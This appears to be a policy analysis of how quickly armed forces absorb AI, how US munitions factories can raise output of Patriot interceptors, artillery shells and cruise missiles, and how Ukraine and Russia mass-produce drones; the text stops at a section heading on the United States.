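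Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, doubt that AI will even out military power between states. They draw on the economics of general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses almost everywhere and need changes in other technologies before they have their full effect. When such a technology reaches the armed forces, it produces what they call a general-purpose military transformation. Its effects are spread over many uses and take a long time to arrive, and some come indirectly, through more productive factories.

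Electricity offers a precedent for how long armed forces may take to absorb AI. Its important military uses turned out to be searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of naval guns, not the electric rays of destruction that writers predicted in the 1890s. Each use spread at its own pace. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The Royal Navy began fitting radio in 1900 and had a patchy global network by 1914, but the German air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. American factories were just as slow to adopt electricity, which took off there only in the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

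Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them gain most from technologies such as electricity and AI. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, and its armed forces funded research, trained scientists and subsidised firms. But its electrical industry depended on foreign parts, which the First World War cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured about 100,000 Russians, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders. To check whether Russia was just poor or badly organised, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which needed only a narrow set of skills, and find that Russia came much closer to Britain. This makes a weak electrical industry the more likely explanation, although it is only one comparison between two countries.

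If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects could take until about the 2050s to appear. That date is very uncertain, partly because the delay depends heavily on the starting point. The Royal Navy took 26 years to adopt radio widely counting from Hertz's experiment, but 14 counting from the first sets on its ships. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

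So far, armed forces have adopted AI faster than they adopted radio. In 1902, 14 years after Hertz's experiment, no navy had used radio in a war. About 14 years after the deep-learning breakthroughs, Ukraine is using AI-guided drones on a large scale and American commanders have run an air campaign with AI's help. Software spreads faster than wiring because a copy costs almost nothing. But Ding and Dafoe describe the spread of many uses across a whole force, and no armed force is close to that with AI.

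The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz is probably right that rivals will get similar models quickly. But fitting a model to hundreds of military jobs takes many ordinary engineers, and Ding and Dafoe expect a broad pool of engineers to matter more than a few star researchers. A state that leads only by having the best model should therefore lose its lead sooner than one with a large AI industry that works closely with its armed forces.

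### Three ways of adopting military AI

Ruzic's article for the US Army War College sorts armed forces by how they buy AI rather than by how good their technology is.

- The Western model puts compliance first. Buyers fix requirements early, and a system must pass reviews, tests and certification before anyone uses it in combat.
- The Russian model does much of the testing in battle. Operators report problems directly to the manufacturer, which changes the next production run and accepts more failures.
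- The Chinese model, as Ruzic describes it, combines advanced civilian technology with rapid military use. The state sends commercial AI to the armed forces through established channels and sets common technical standards for both.

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that no country could copy in peacetime. Charities raise money for urgent needs within days, the government's Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks, and developers work close to the front.

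The models differ most in how much failure a state tolerates before and after it sends a weapon to the front. Western forces find more faults in trials, while Russian forces let their soldiers find them in combat. Neither approach is always better, because a failed attack drone is a small loss but a fault in an air-defence system could lead to the loss of a city.

Ruzic exaggerates how much faster Russia is than the West by comparing the five to ten years that a whole new Western programme takes with the weeks that Russia needs to change a drone already in service. Western firms can also make changes quickly. Ruzic reports that German contractors send software updates to Ukraine based on combat feedback. Comparing updates with updates would show a much smaller gap.

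The evidence for the Chinese model is the weakest, because Ruzic infers it from exercises, policy papers and military writing rather than from records of how China buys weapons. Ding and Dafoe cite older research that found weak links between China's civilian and military sectors in information technology. China may have strengthened those links since, but outsiders can't yet tell whether its armed forces adopt AI faster than America's or just announce more adoption.

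### What governments changed in 2025 and 2026

The American strategy that set the 30-day target also states that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. It merged overlapping innovation offices, although The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not reflect the change.

The biggest planned change is a new headquarters. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robot warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from all the services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would also get "service-like authorities", powers such as buying equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services.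 Hegseth wants it to have operators and engineers work together in short cycles of trial and improvement, and to let front-line units decide more of the spending. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that each military department is also phasing in new job specialties for autonomous warfare, so that people can make a career of it.

None of this is in operation yet. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

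- 4 December 2026: direct the services to set up career fields for robotics
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress on the command's legal powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operating capability

A new combatant command needs legislation. The project's leaders write that, if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate powers the department already has. That might produce a headquarters on time but with less control over money. A year is quick for a reorganisation of this size but longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models.

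Project Agincourt's leaders plan to judge the autonomous warfare command by how quickly a problem in the field gets a working solution that the forces can use at scale (*Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). If they publish that figure, it will be much better evidence of absorption than counts of users.

Changes elsewhere are harder to date. In July 2025 Ukraine invited foreign manufacturers to test their systems at the front under its "Test in Ukraine" scheme. Ruzic reports that Luke Pollard, Britain's minister for defence readiness, wants to cut procurement from six years to two, but this has not yet happened. Ruzic describes no comparable reform in Russia, where the fast channel between ZALA and its operators grew out of the war. In March 2026 China held an exercise off Zhuhai in which uncrewed boats patrolled and intercepted as a group. The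 Cipher Brief adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has become part of China's effort to modernise its military healthcare, which suggests that China's armed forces may also adopt AI first in office and support work.

### How many people uncrewed forces need

Harrison's report on mobilization finds that American uncrewed aircraft need as many personnel as crewed ones, and that commanders often fly them more frequently and for longer. This experience offers little support for the idea that AI could replace soldiers one for one and so let a state enlarge its forces without recruiting.

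Remotely piloted surveillance aircraft had lower personnel costs per aircraft and per flying hour than crewed ones, according to Harrison (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*. But CSIS, which published the study, notes that high demand from commanders prevented any overall cut in personnel. For example, if remote control halves the people needed per flying hour and commanders then order twice as many hours, the force employs just as many people and gets twice as much surveillance. This makes the force stronger but doesn't free anyone for other work.

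More autonomy could change how many people a drone unit needs, whereas remote control only moves the pilot to the ground. Take a hypothetical unit of 100 people in which 30 fly the aircraft, 30 study the video and 40 do repairs and supply. If each operator can manage five aircraft instead of one and software halves the work of watching video, the unit needs 6 + 15 + 40 = 61 people. Even if software did all the flying and watching, the unit would still need the 40 people in repairs and supply until robots could do repairs as well. The force would also need new specialists to test the models and retrain them when the enemy changes its tactics.

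One-way attack drones need little repair because they don't come back, but a factory must build a replacement for each one. Autonomy therefore reduces the need for personnel most in forces that use cheap, expendable machines, and those forces depend most on production.

### Could war or better AI shorten the wait?

Most of the delays above come from peacetime rules, and a government can drop many of those rules in an emergency. E-IR's *Technology and Military Diffusion* argues that crises can greatly speed up military change and points to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Developers there can get a new device to the front in weeks, but even in an existential war, AI-guided drones took a year or two to come into wide use.

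In wartime, armed forces can also rush equipment into service before it works. They put radios in aircraft between 1916 and 1918, and Ding and Dafoe describe the results as very ineffective. A state that waits until a war to reorganise must do so while it is losing weapons. In the earlier worked example with flat output, a state that spends a year reorganising loses nearly its whole stock.

Unlike electricity, AI may do much of the work of its own adoption. A model that works like a skilled recruit could read the manuals, use the existing screens and take orders in plain language, so the unit would need to change less. It could also write the code that connects old databases, prepare the documents for security approval and run thousands of simulated tests. The rapid spread of GenAI.mil is some evidence that AI can be adopted with less change, because people began using it without anyone redesigning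 their jobs.

This would shorten the technical steps much more than the ones that depend on permission. Even a very capable model is not much use without access to classified information and internal communications, and the models used by the official quoted at the start were in roughly that position. The US Navy took 15 years to absorb radio because its officers understood that it would reduce their independence, not because they lacked skill. A staff officer whose section an AI could replace may be reluctant for a similar reason.

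The largest gains from AI may still require armed forces to reorganise. Factories got the most from electricity after they replaced the central shaft that drove the whole floor with a separate motor for each machine. An armed force gets some of the benefit of AI quickly by giving every existing post an AI assistant. It could get much more by reconsidering which posts it still needs, but it would have to overrule the people who hold them.

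As a rough guess, a large peacetime force with good access to AI could put new models into office work and planning within a year, and reorganise a substantial part of its combat units in three to seven years. A serious war, or AI that handles most of the integration work, might cut the time for reorganisation to one or two years. That is far quicker than electrification, but slow enough for a rival seven months behind to catch up if its own forces reorganise faster.

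## Raising output from existing weapons factories

When better software can no longer make each weapon more effective, a state has to make more weapons, and the quickest way is to run its existing factories harder. Surge capacity is the extra output those factories can reach without new buildings or major new machinery. The United States has tried to use its surge capacity since 2022, first for artillery shells and then for missiles, with mixed results.

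### How a factory makes more without growing

Cancian and Park explain the three production rates that the Pentagon's budget documents list for each missile. The lowest is just enough to keep the line running. The middle rate is based on one eight-hour shift, five days a week. The highest is based on several shifts using the tools the plant already has.

One shift uses 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Three shifts on weekdays use 120, so a plant running one shift could in principle triple its output without buying more machines. The plant that makes the PAC-3 MSE Patriot interceptor produces about 650 a year, and its maximum rate with existing tools is 2,000, also about three times as many.

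Before a weapons factory can run extra shifts, its managers have to hire and train workers and get idle machines working again. Tripling output also takes three times as many parts, and few suppliers will expand without firm orders. The factory may also need a second set of test equipment, because every missile has to pass through it.

Suppose a plant can get 60 rocket motors, test 50 seekers and assemble 150 missiles a month. It delivers 50 missiles, and a second assembly shift adds nothing. A second seeker tester raises output to 60, where the supply of motors becomes the limit. If the motor supplier then doubles its output, the plant delivers 100 missiles, and seeker testing is the limit again.

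This may be why extra money often adds little output. Peddicord, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Defense Industrial Base Is Not Maxed Out* that a lack of supplier capacity is only part of the problem, and that large funding increases don't reliably lead to more weapons. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on such problems, so they have some interest in finding that better management would help. But their argument fits the example above, where a plant could easily spend its whole budget on assembly and gain nothing.

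### One interceptor from contract to delivery

The PAC-3 MSE has a solid-fuel rocket motor that burns in two pulses, small motors that steer it, a device that throws fragments at the target, and a seeker that guides it in the last seconds. L3Harris makes the motors and the fragment device, and Boeing makes the seeker. Lockheed Martin assembles the missile in Camden, Arkansas.

The orders took most of 2026 to reach the suppliers. In January, the Pentagon and Lockheed signed a framework agreement for the planned expansion to 2,000 interceptors a year. A contract for the first year followed in April. In July, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that the full seven-year contract was worth up to $58.62 billion. L3Harris announced its $4.7 billion contract on 8 September (Giangreco, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, 2026). Australian Defence Magazine reported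 Boeing's contract on 6 October, nearly nine months after the framework agreement (*Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*, 2026).

Both suppliers began preparing before they received their contracts. L3Harris broke ground on two new motor plants in June, and Boeing had already signed a seven-year agreement to triple seeker capacity (NAM, *DOD, Boeing and Lockheed Martin Reach Deal to Triple Seeker Production*). Several of the contracts also let work start before the two sides agree on a price.

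| Part or step | Company | Main order | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket motor and steering motors | L3Harris | Announced September 2026 | Two new plants operating by 2027 |
| Seeker | Boeing | Reported October 2026 | Triple the capacity under a seven-year agreement |
| Final assembly | Lockheed Martin | July 2026 | Triple the capacity by the end of 2030 |
| Missiles in the 2027 budget | All three | Depends on Congress | First delivery in May 2029 |

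CSIS's lead times of 25 to 51 months are for whole missiles, but the delivery forecast gives a rough upper limit for the parts. The forecast date, May 2029, is 31 months after the start of fiscal year 2027. If the contract takes six months to sign, as in the JASSM forecast, the motor and the seeker each have to arrive within about 25 months of signing. Some of that time is probably spent waiting behind earlier orders, so making the parts may take much less.

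If the existing tools can already make 2,000 interceptors a year, it is odd that Lockheed needs until the end of 2030 and is spending $8 to $9 billion on more than 20 sites, some of which make other missiles. The 2,000 figure most likely describes final assembly, while motors, seekers and other parts set a much lower limit. That would fit Harrison's view that the tightest limits arise before final assembly. Lockheed has also raised its goal quickly. In November, before the framework agreement, a company executive was aiming for 750 a year by 2027, according to Shephard's *Lockheed's deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*.

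### Artillery shells

Shells are much simpler than interceptors, and the Army has been trying to make more of them for over four years. It made about 14,000 standard 155 mm shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025. Output reached 40,000 a month around the summer of 2024 and then stopped rising. Nearly a year later, Minadeo (2025) reported the same rate in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*. By then the Army had moved its deadline to the spring of 2026.

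It missed that deadline badly. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found a rate of only 36,000 a month in March 2026. The inspector general also gave figures for the plants that make the metal shell bodies:

| Plant | Monthly goal | Monthly output, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
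| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |

The inspector general called metal parts "the limiting factor", according to Army Times (2026). But the four plants together made about 46,000 shell bodies a month, 10,000 more than the number of finished shells. Some of the extra bodies may be waiting for explosives, or the filling plants may have their own problems. The main filling line, in Iowa, dates from the Second World War and is near the end of its life, according to *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa* (Chambers, 2026).

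The Army nearly tripled its output in about two years but has not increased it since. Even if every older plant met its goal, output would reach only 71,000. The other 30,000 depended on a new factory that hasn't worked.

The European Union set a goal of having the capacity to make two million shells a year by the end of 2025, or about 167,000 a month. Comparing that goal with actual US production would overstate Europe's relative output.

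### Two cruise missiles

Steady orders seem to matter more than a weapon's complexity. The United States fired roughly as many JASSMs as Tomahawks in the first 39 days of the Iran war, but Cancian and Park expect the JASSM stock to recover within about a year, long before the Tomahawk stock does.

Over the past decade, the Air Force bought nearly 500 JASSM cruise missiles a year, while the armed forces bought an average of 86 Tomahawks. The JASSM factory was therefore already running at its maximum rate when the war started, and large deliveries were on the way. Cancian gave this as the reason for the difference between the two missiles in an interview with Federal News Network (2026). That steady buying also leaves the JASSM line with little surge capacity, so it could not speed up much in a longer war either.

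RTX, which makes the Tomahawk missile, plans to raise annual production capacity to more than 1,000, and CSIS reports that the company signed a $22.9 billion contract in August 2026. The wait between contract and first delivery is still 34 months.

### How long the Iran war's losses will take to replace

The figures below combine stock estimates from CSIS, including those the Associated Press reported in Fortune in August, with Cancian and Park's forecasts from May. THAAD is a ground-based interceptor for ballistic missiles, the SM-3 and SM-6 are ship-launched interceptors, and PrSM is a new Army ballistic missile.

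| Missile | Use or change in stock | Forecast return to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | More than 1,000 fired | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | From 2,330 to about 800 | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | From 452 to about 230–280 | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Less heavy use | Early 2029 |
| JASSM | More than 1,100 fired | Within about a year |
| PrSM | Limited use | Within months |

The forecast for replacing Patriot missiles depends heavily on who gets the new ones. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) reports that the United States and its allies fired at least 1,700 in five weeks, and estimates that replacing them would take three years at 600 a year. That estimate assumes that every new missile goes toward replacing those fired. But the United States has been getting only half of the output, and its stock alone is about 1,540 below its prewar level.

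Starting in August 2026, filling that gap would take until about the spring of 2031 if output stayed at 650 interceptors a year and half went to American forces. If output instead rose steadily to 2,000 a year by the end of 2030, the gap would close in mid-2029. If the United States also kept every interceptor for itself, it could finish in the spring of 2028, but Ukraine and 17 other countries would get none until then. These dates assume no more fighting.

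Returning to the prewar level might not be enough, because planners thought the old stocks were too small for a war with China. *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026), from the Washington security institute JINSA, estimates that even with full funding, stocks of Patriots, THAADs, Tomahawks and the long-range JASSM would take roughly 3.5 to 6 years to reach the levels the National Defense Strategy requires. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that existing kinds of weapons cannot provide enough strength within two years to defeat a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

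### Pressure on the manufacturers

By the summer of 2026 the government was openly impatient with munitions makers. President Trump met them at the White House in late June. According to The Standard's *Trump meets munitions makers amid push to replenish weapons stockpiles*, one person briefed on the meeting described the opening message as "you're not doing enough." Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, disputed some of the companies' claims about their progress.

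At a summit in Pennsylvania on 14 July, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told defence executives, "Please go faster. Think bolder." *Pressure mounts on US defense executives to boost weapons production* (Renshaw, 2026) also reports that Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's head of buying, pointed to roughly $20 billion of private investment in factories. On 5 August, Feinberg gave companies 21 days to submit plans for faster deliveries or higher output.

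The letter could help fairly soon if companies add shifts to build missiles that are already on order. It will take much longer to help with new orders. A Pentagon spokesman told reporters that the plans would inform the budget for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. With a lead time of 25 months, the shortest in CSIS's range, the first missiles from that budget would arrive in late 2029.

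Long contracts have probably increased investment more than government pressure has. CSIS finds that listed companies with framework agreements spent 31 percent more on buildings and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Most of that quarter came before the White House meeting, and all of it came before the July summit and Feinberg's letter. The companies are still taking a risk, since 92 percent of the Patriot missiles in the 2027 budget request depended on a spending bill that Congress might not pass.

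### Why there is so little spare capacity

For about thirty years the Pentagon encouraged companies to get rid of the capacity it now wants. In the autumn of 1993, with the Cold War over, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the largest defence companies to a dinner later known as the "last supper". Norm Augustine, who then ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, recalls the Pentagon saying that there were too many companies with half-full factories and high overheads. Companies merged until only five or six large ones remained, and Harrison writes that the industry was left with much less total capacity.

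The Pentagon had a good reason at the time, because unused capacity raises the price of each missile. If a plant costs $100 million a year to keep open regardless of output, that adds $100,000 to the price of each missile when the plant builds 1,000 a year, and $200,000 when it builds 500. A government that expects peace will usually see the extra $100,000 as waste and choose the cheaper missile, though the spare capacity would be useful in a war.

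Companies may also have a reason to keep out competitors. ProPublica reports that in 2020 the Army hired a small Pennsylvania company to be a second source of shell bodies, and that General Dynamics then bought it. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only company making them in the United States.

Shared subcontractors add to the problem of mergers among the largest companies. Harrison points out that several large companies may bid for the same weapon while relying on one subcontractor for an important part. The Pentagon knows little about these smaller firms and even less about their suppliers. If several missiles need a component from one such firm, raising the output of all of them at once could be much harder than the plan for any single missile suggests.

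Unsteady orders make this worse. If a small supplier hires people for one large order and has to dismiss them the next year, it will be slower to hire again. This is the main argument for seven-year contracts, although they tie the government to weapons that a better design might replace.

There has been some improvement. About 5,000 new firms entered the defence industry in each of the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to CSIS, and start-ups have begun competing with the established makers of rocket motors. But the number of new firms is little guide to whether any of them makes a scarce part. According to the same CSIS study, quoted in Marine Corps Times (2026), there is "a long way to go" on lead times, stockpiles and supply chains.

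### The learning curve

Factories usually get cheaper and faster as they gain experience. The learning curve describes this with a simple formula:

- cost of unit n = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Here n is the total number of units the factory has made, and b measures how fast the unit cost falls as n grows. If each doubling of n cuts the unit cost by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The 64th unit comes after six doublings, so it costs 0.8^6, or about 26 percent, as much as the first. If the first cost $1 million, the 64th would cost about $262,000.

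The 20 percent figure is an assumption, and the actual figure varies by product. The curve can also flatten or reverse temporarily when a plant adds a shift of inexperienced workers.

Learning helps new weapons far more than old ones because their cumulative output doubles quickly at first. A line that has already made 3,000 missiles and builds 650 a year would take 4.6 years to double its total and save another 20 percent. Even at 2,000 a year, six doublings would take nearly a century. A new design that has reached 100 units completes six doublings by its 6,400th unit, which is one reason cheap drones can improve so much faster.

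Lockheed wants to raise Patriot capacity to 3.3 times its current level while the workforce at Camden grows from 1,200 to about 1,850. If all of them work on Patriots, each person has to produce more than twice as many as before. If doubling total output cuts the labour per missile by 20 percent, output per worker rises by only 25 percent. Most of the gain in output per worker therefore has to come from better tools or from moving work elsewhere.

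### What AI could shorten

AI could help weapons factories with at least four jobs: paperwork, scheduling, inspection and redesign. Few results have been measured in these factories so far, so the size of the gains is mostly guesswork.

Paperwork is the easiest stage to speed up, but it is a small part of the wait. Signing the contract takes only 6 of the 53 months forecast for the 2027 order of JASSM missiles, so the order would still take 47 months if AI removed that stage. Multiyear contracts can save some of the same time without AI.

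Scheduling could matter more. In the earlier example, buying a second seeker tester raised output by ten missiles a month, while adding an assembly shift didn't raise it at all. Software that tracked every part from every supplier could find such shortages months earlier. Cushman reports in *GD–OTS teams with Deterrence to bring AI to manufacturing facilities* that General Dynamics' munitions division has hired a company called Deterrence to apply AI to its factories. The announcement promises better efficiency and throughput, but the factories have not yet reported results.

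The value of better inspection depends on how much of its output a factory now rejects. If a plant rejects 20 percent of its motors and AI finds the cause early enough to cut that to 5 percent, the plant gets 19 percent more good motors from the same machines. A plant that rejects only 2 percent has almost nothing to gain, unless inspection itself is slowing production.

Redesign probably offers the largest gain. Lockheed has announced a simpler Patriot interceptor that it expects to cost less than half as much as the PAC-3 MSE. If production experience alone cut costs by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, halving the cost would take about three doublings. AI could help engineers find designs that use fewer parts, or parts that several suppliers already make. A new design would still need flight tests, and Lockheed has not yet shown that it can build its simpler interceptor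 at the expected cost.

### The automated factory that made no shells

The new shell plant in Mesquite is a warning about automation, although its problems had little to do with AI. ProPublica reconstructed what happened from interviews with 36 current and former employees of General Dynamics and the government. The company filled the plant with robots and Turkish machines that shape hot steel by spinning and rolling it. The Army chose this method partly because the equipment was already available.

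The machines had been designed for an older shell made from a different steel. The Army approved the deal without requiring a demonstration that they could make the newer shell, and it ordered three production lines without knowing whether any would work. Former workers describe robots catching fire and dropping blocks of steel, and presses that had to be hit regularly with a sledgehammer. By July 2026 the project had cost $533 million and had not produced a usable shell.

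General Dynamics says ProPublica "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances", and the Army says it could not run formal tests until all the machinery was in place. But the inspector general also found that the plant had made no usable parts, so the main result is not in dispute.

Better AI might have noticed the mismatch between the machines and the steel, but several people already knew about it and went ahead because they were in a hurry. AI might also have helped fix the machines, but it would have needed data that the Turkish supplier, Repkon, was unwilling to share. Former employees say Repkon refused to give them the passwords for important equipment. The cheapest protection would have been to make a few hundred good shells on one line before buying the other two.

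### How much faster could it get?

Besides speeding up single tasks, a much more capable AI could guide new workers through unfamiliar jobs, so that extra shifts become productive sooner. It could also search thousands of small firms for one able to make a scarce part, and prepare the evidence that the part is safe to use. If this worked, it would ease the shortages of suppliers and skills, which limit output more than administrative delays do.

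Some steps would remain slow. Propellant has to cure, and engineers have to fire some motors to check whether a new batch works. A forging press can make only so many shell bodies an hour, even if AI plans its schedule. AI also can't make a supplier expand without an order or make Congress pass a budget.

As a rough guess, very good AI might cut the time to complete the JASSM order from 53 months to about 36, with two months to sign the contract, 26 more to the first delivery and another eight to the last. A government that had ordered parts in advance could do better, with or without AI. If making more of the scarce parts requires new machines rather than better management, AI could save only a few months.

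## Mass-producing cheap drones

Even with very good AI, a new order of cruise missiles would probably take about three years to complete, but cheap drones arrive much sooner. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and about four million in 2025, even though Russia was bombing Ukrainian factories. The United States has far more money but started later, and has so far received only a small part of the drones it ordered.

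### Why drones scale faster than missiles

The most common Ukrainian attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches its camera feed through a headset. Just Security puts the price at $300 to $400. Many companies sell the frames, batteries, cameras and radios, so a builder who can't get a particular camera can usually fit another. A missile maker, by contrast, often has to wait for the only supplier of its seeker.

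FPV drones are also easy to assemble. *Game of drones* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, describes how volunteers raised money and built drones in home workshops when the army had too few. OSW counts 41 new aircraft companies in Ukraine in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and attributes almost all of the growth to drones. More than 160 companies now make FPV drones, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). With so many makers, an air strike on one workshop reduces total output only slightly. The disadvantage is that Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models of uneven quality.

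Long-range one-way attack drones are harder to build but still fairly simple. The best known is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia makes under the name Geran-2. It is about 3.5 metres long, and a 50-horsepower piston engine carries it hundreds of kilometres. Few missile factories could run on a workforce as inexperienced as the one at Russia's main Geran-2 plant, at Alabuga in Tatarstan. The Kyiv Independent reports that the plant has used assembly workers as young as 14 and more than a thousand women recruited abroad.

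Drone makers can also change their designs without years of testing. *From Shahed to Geran*, a CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar and Nicole Errera, describes a Geran from November 2023 with a mobile-phone modem taped to its tail fin in a 3D-printed box. By early 2025 a similar modem was standard equipment. Ukraine shot down another Geran in October 2025, seven days after the factory had installed its satellite receiver. The report describes this cycle as taking weeks, which is true of the trip from factory to battlefield, but the modem took more than a year to go from experiment to standard part.

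### Ukraine's output

Several counts of Ukraine's drones conflict, and some mix up output, capacity and plans. The last doubling time in the table uses a base of four million drones. Doubling time in months is 8.3 (0.69 times 12) divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of one year's output to the previous year's.

| Year | Drones of all types | Doubling time since the previous year |
|---|---|---|
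| 2022 | 3,000–5,000 | – |
| 2023 | 300,000–800,000 | About 2 months |
| 2024 | About 2.2 million | 4–8 months |
| 2025 | 4–4.5 million | 12–14 months |
| 2026 (forecasts) | 5–10 million | 9–37 months |

The 2022 figure and the lowest one for 2023 come from a study by the Kyiv School of Economics and Brave1, which Kabachynskyi summarises. For 2023, Georgetown Security Studies Review gives 600,000 and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) gives 800,000. Sources agree much more closely on 2024 and 2025. The doubling time is only two months mostly because Ukraine was making so few drones at the start.

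In January, a deputy defence minister announced a plan for seven million drones in 2026. In June, President Zelensky expected Ukraine to make about ten million by the end of the year (Костенко (2026), in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*). A month later, he described ten million as current annual output and set a target of 20 million with foreign support (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Independent analysts cited by TechRadar expect only five or six million.

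Procurement figures suggest that Ukraine's drone production has grown in 2026. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many. That is a rise in deliveries of almost 270 percent, not 370, and it measures one agency's purchases rather than national production. Some of the increase may come from the agency taking over purchases that army units or charities used to make. Seven or eight million drones seems a reasonable guess for national production in 2026.

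The money Ukraine spent on drones grew more slowly than the number it built. According to OSW, sales of Ukrainian-made drones rose from 23.6 billion hryvnias in 2023 to 42.9 billion in 2024, a rate that doubles sales about every 14 months. Companies' total revenue grew faster, doubling in about ten months. But the number of drones doubled every four to eight months, so much of the increase must have come from smaller or cheaper drones. A state that wants larger drones should expect output to grow at a rate closer to that of sales and revenue.

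By 2025, assembly capacity no longer seemed to limit Ukraine's drone output. The country's security council puts capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year as of 2026, while The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025) reports that the armed forces expected three million in 2025. OSW describes corruption and slow procurement, which certification rules lengthened further. In June 2025 the defence ministry opened a website where brigades can order drones directly from approved makers. This should reduce the paperwork, but Ukraine would still import many components, including most of its motors.

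It is hard to tell how many drones reach the front. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. Three million drones a year, shared equally among 100 brigades, would give each brigade 2,500 a month. Either OSW's estimate was out of date when it appeared in October 2025, or many drones go to specialised units, break down or never arrive.

### Russia's output

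Russia received its first Iranian drones in August 2022 and then agreed to pay $1.75 billion to build them at Alabuga. FDD's Long War Journal (2023) describes the leaked schedule: 600 drones from Iranian kits, then 1,332 with Russian airframes, then 4,068 with Russian engines, for a total of 6,000 by September 2025. The factory reached that total about a year early.

| Period | Attack drones per month | What the figure measures |
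|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 230 | Output at Alabuga |
| January–September 2024 | 640 | Output at Alabuga |
| September 2025 | Up to 2,700 | Russian capacity for the Geran-2 |
| October 2026 | About 4,000–6,000 | Russian output of all Geran types |

Russia produced 2,738 drones in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent (2024), citing CNN. *Russia ramps up Shahed drone production to 2,700 per month* (Diakonov, 2025) attributes its figure to Ukrainian military intelligence. On these figures, Russian output doubled every seven to eight months until the autumn of 2025. Since then, the doubling time has been somewhere between 12 and 24 months.

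The range for 2026 is wide because the reports conflict. NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026), also citing Ukrainian intelligence, gives about 4,000 jet-powered drones and 2,000 of the older Geran-2 a month. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives only 2,000 jet-powered drones. Ukrainian intelligence has a reason to emphasise the threat, since Ukraine is asking its allies for air defences, but it also has the best information.

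Larger totals usually include decoys, which Russia makes from plywood and foam to draw fire. NV's total of about 10,000 drones a month includes decoys and reconnaissance drones. Ukrinform's *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Russian orders grew from about 12,000 in 2024 to over 100,000 in 2026, roughly an eightfold rise. If 40 percent of the later order is decoys and the earlier order had none, orders for attack drones rose only about fivefold.

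Launch counts provide a separate check on the production capacity Ukraine reported. The Institute for Science and International Security counts 54,538 launches in 2025, of which about 32,000 were attack drones (Anokhin 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*). That is about 2,700 attack drones a month, close to the reported capacity. But launches stopped growing in the summer of 2025 and stayed at around 5,300 a month, including decoys. Anokhin suggests that factories had reached their limit or run short of parts, and that newer drones with live video needed trained operators.

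Growth has since resumed, though materials may limit it again. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked plans for a carbon-fibre plant that could supply another 28,000 drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 percent, but not until 2029. A long-range drone programme can therefore expand quickly for a few years and then have to wait for the same kind of new plant that a missile programme needs.

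### The United States starts late

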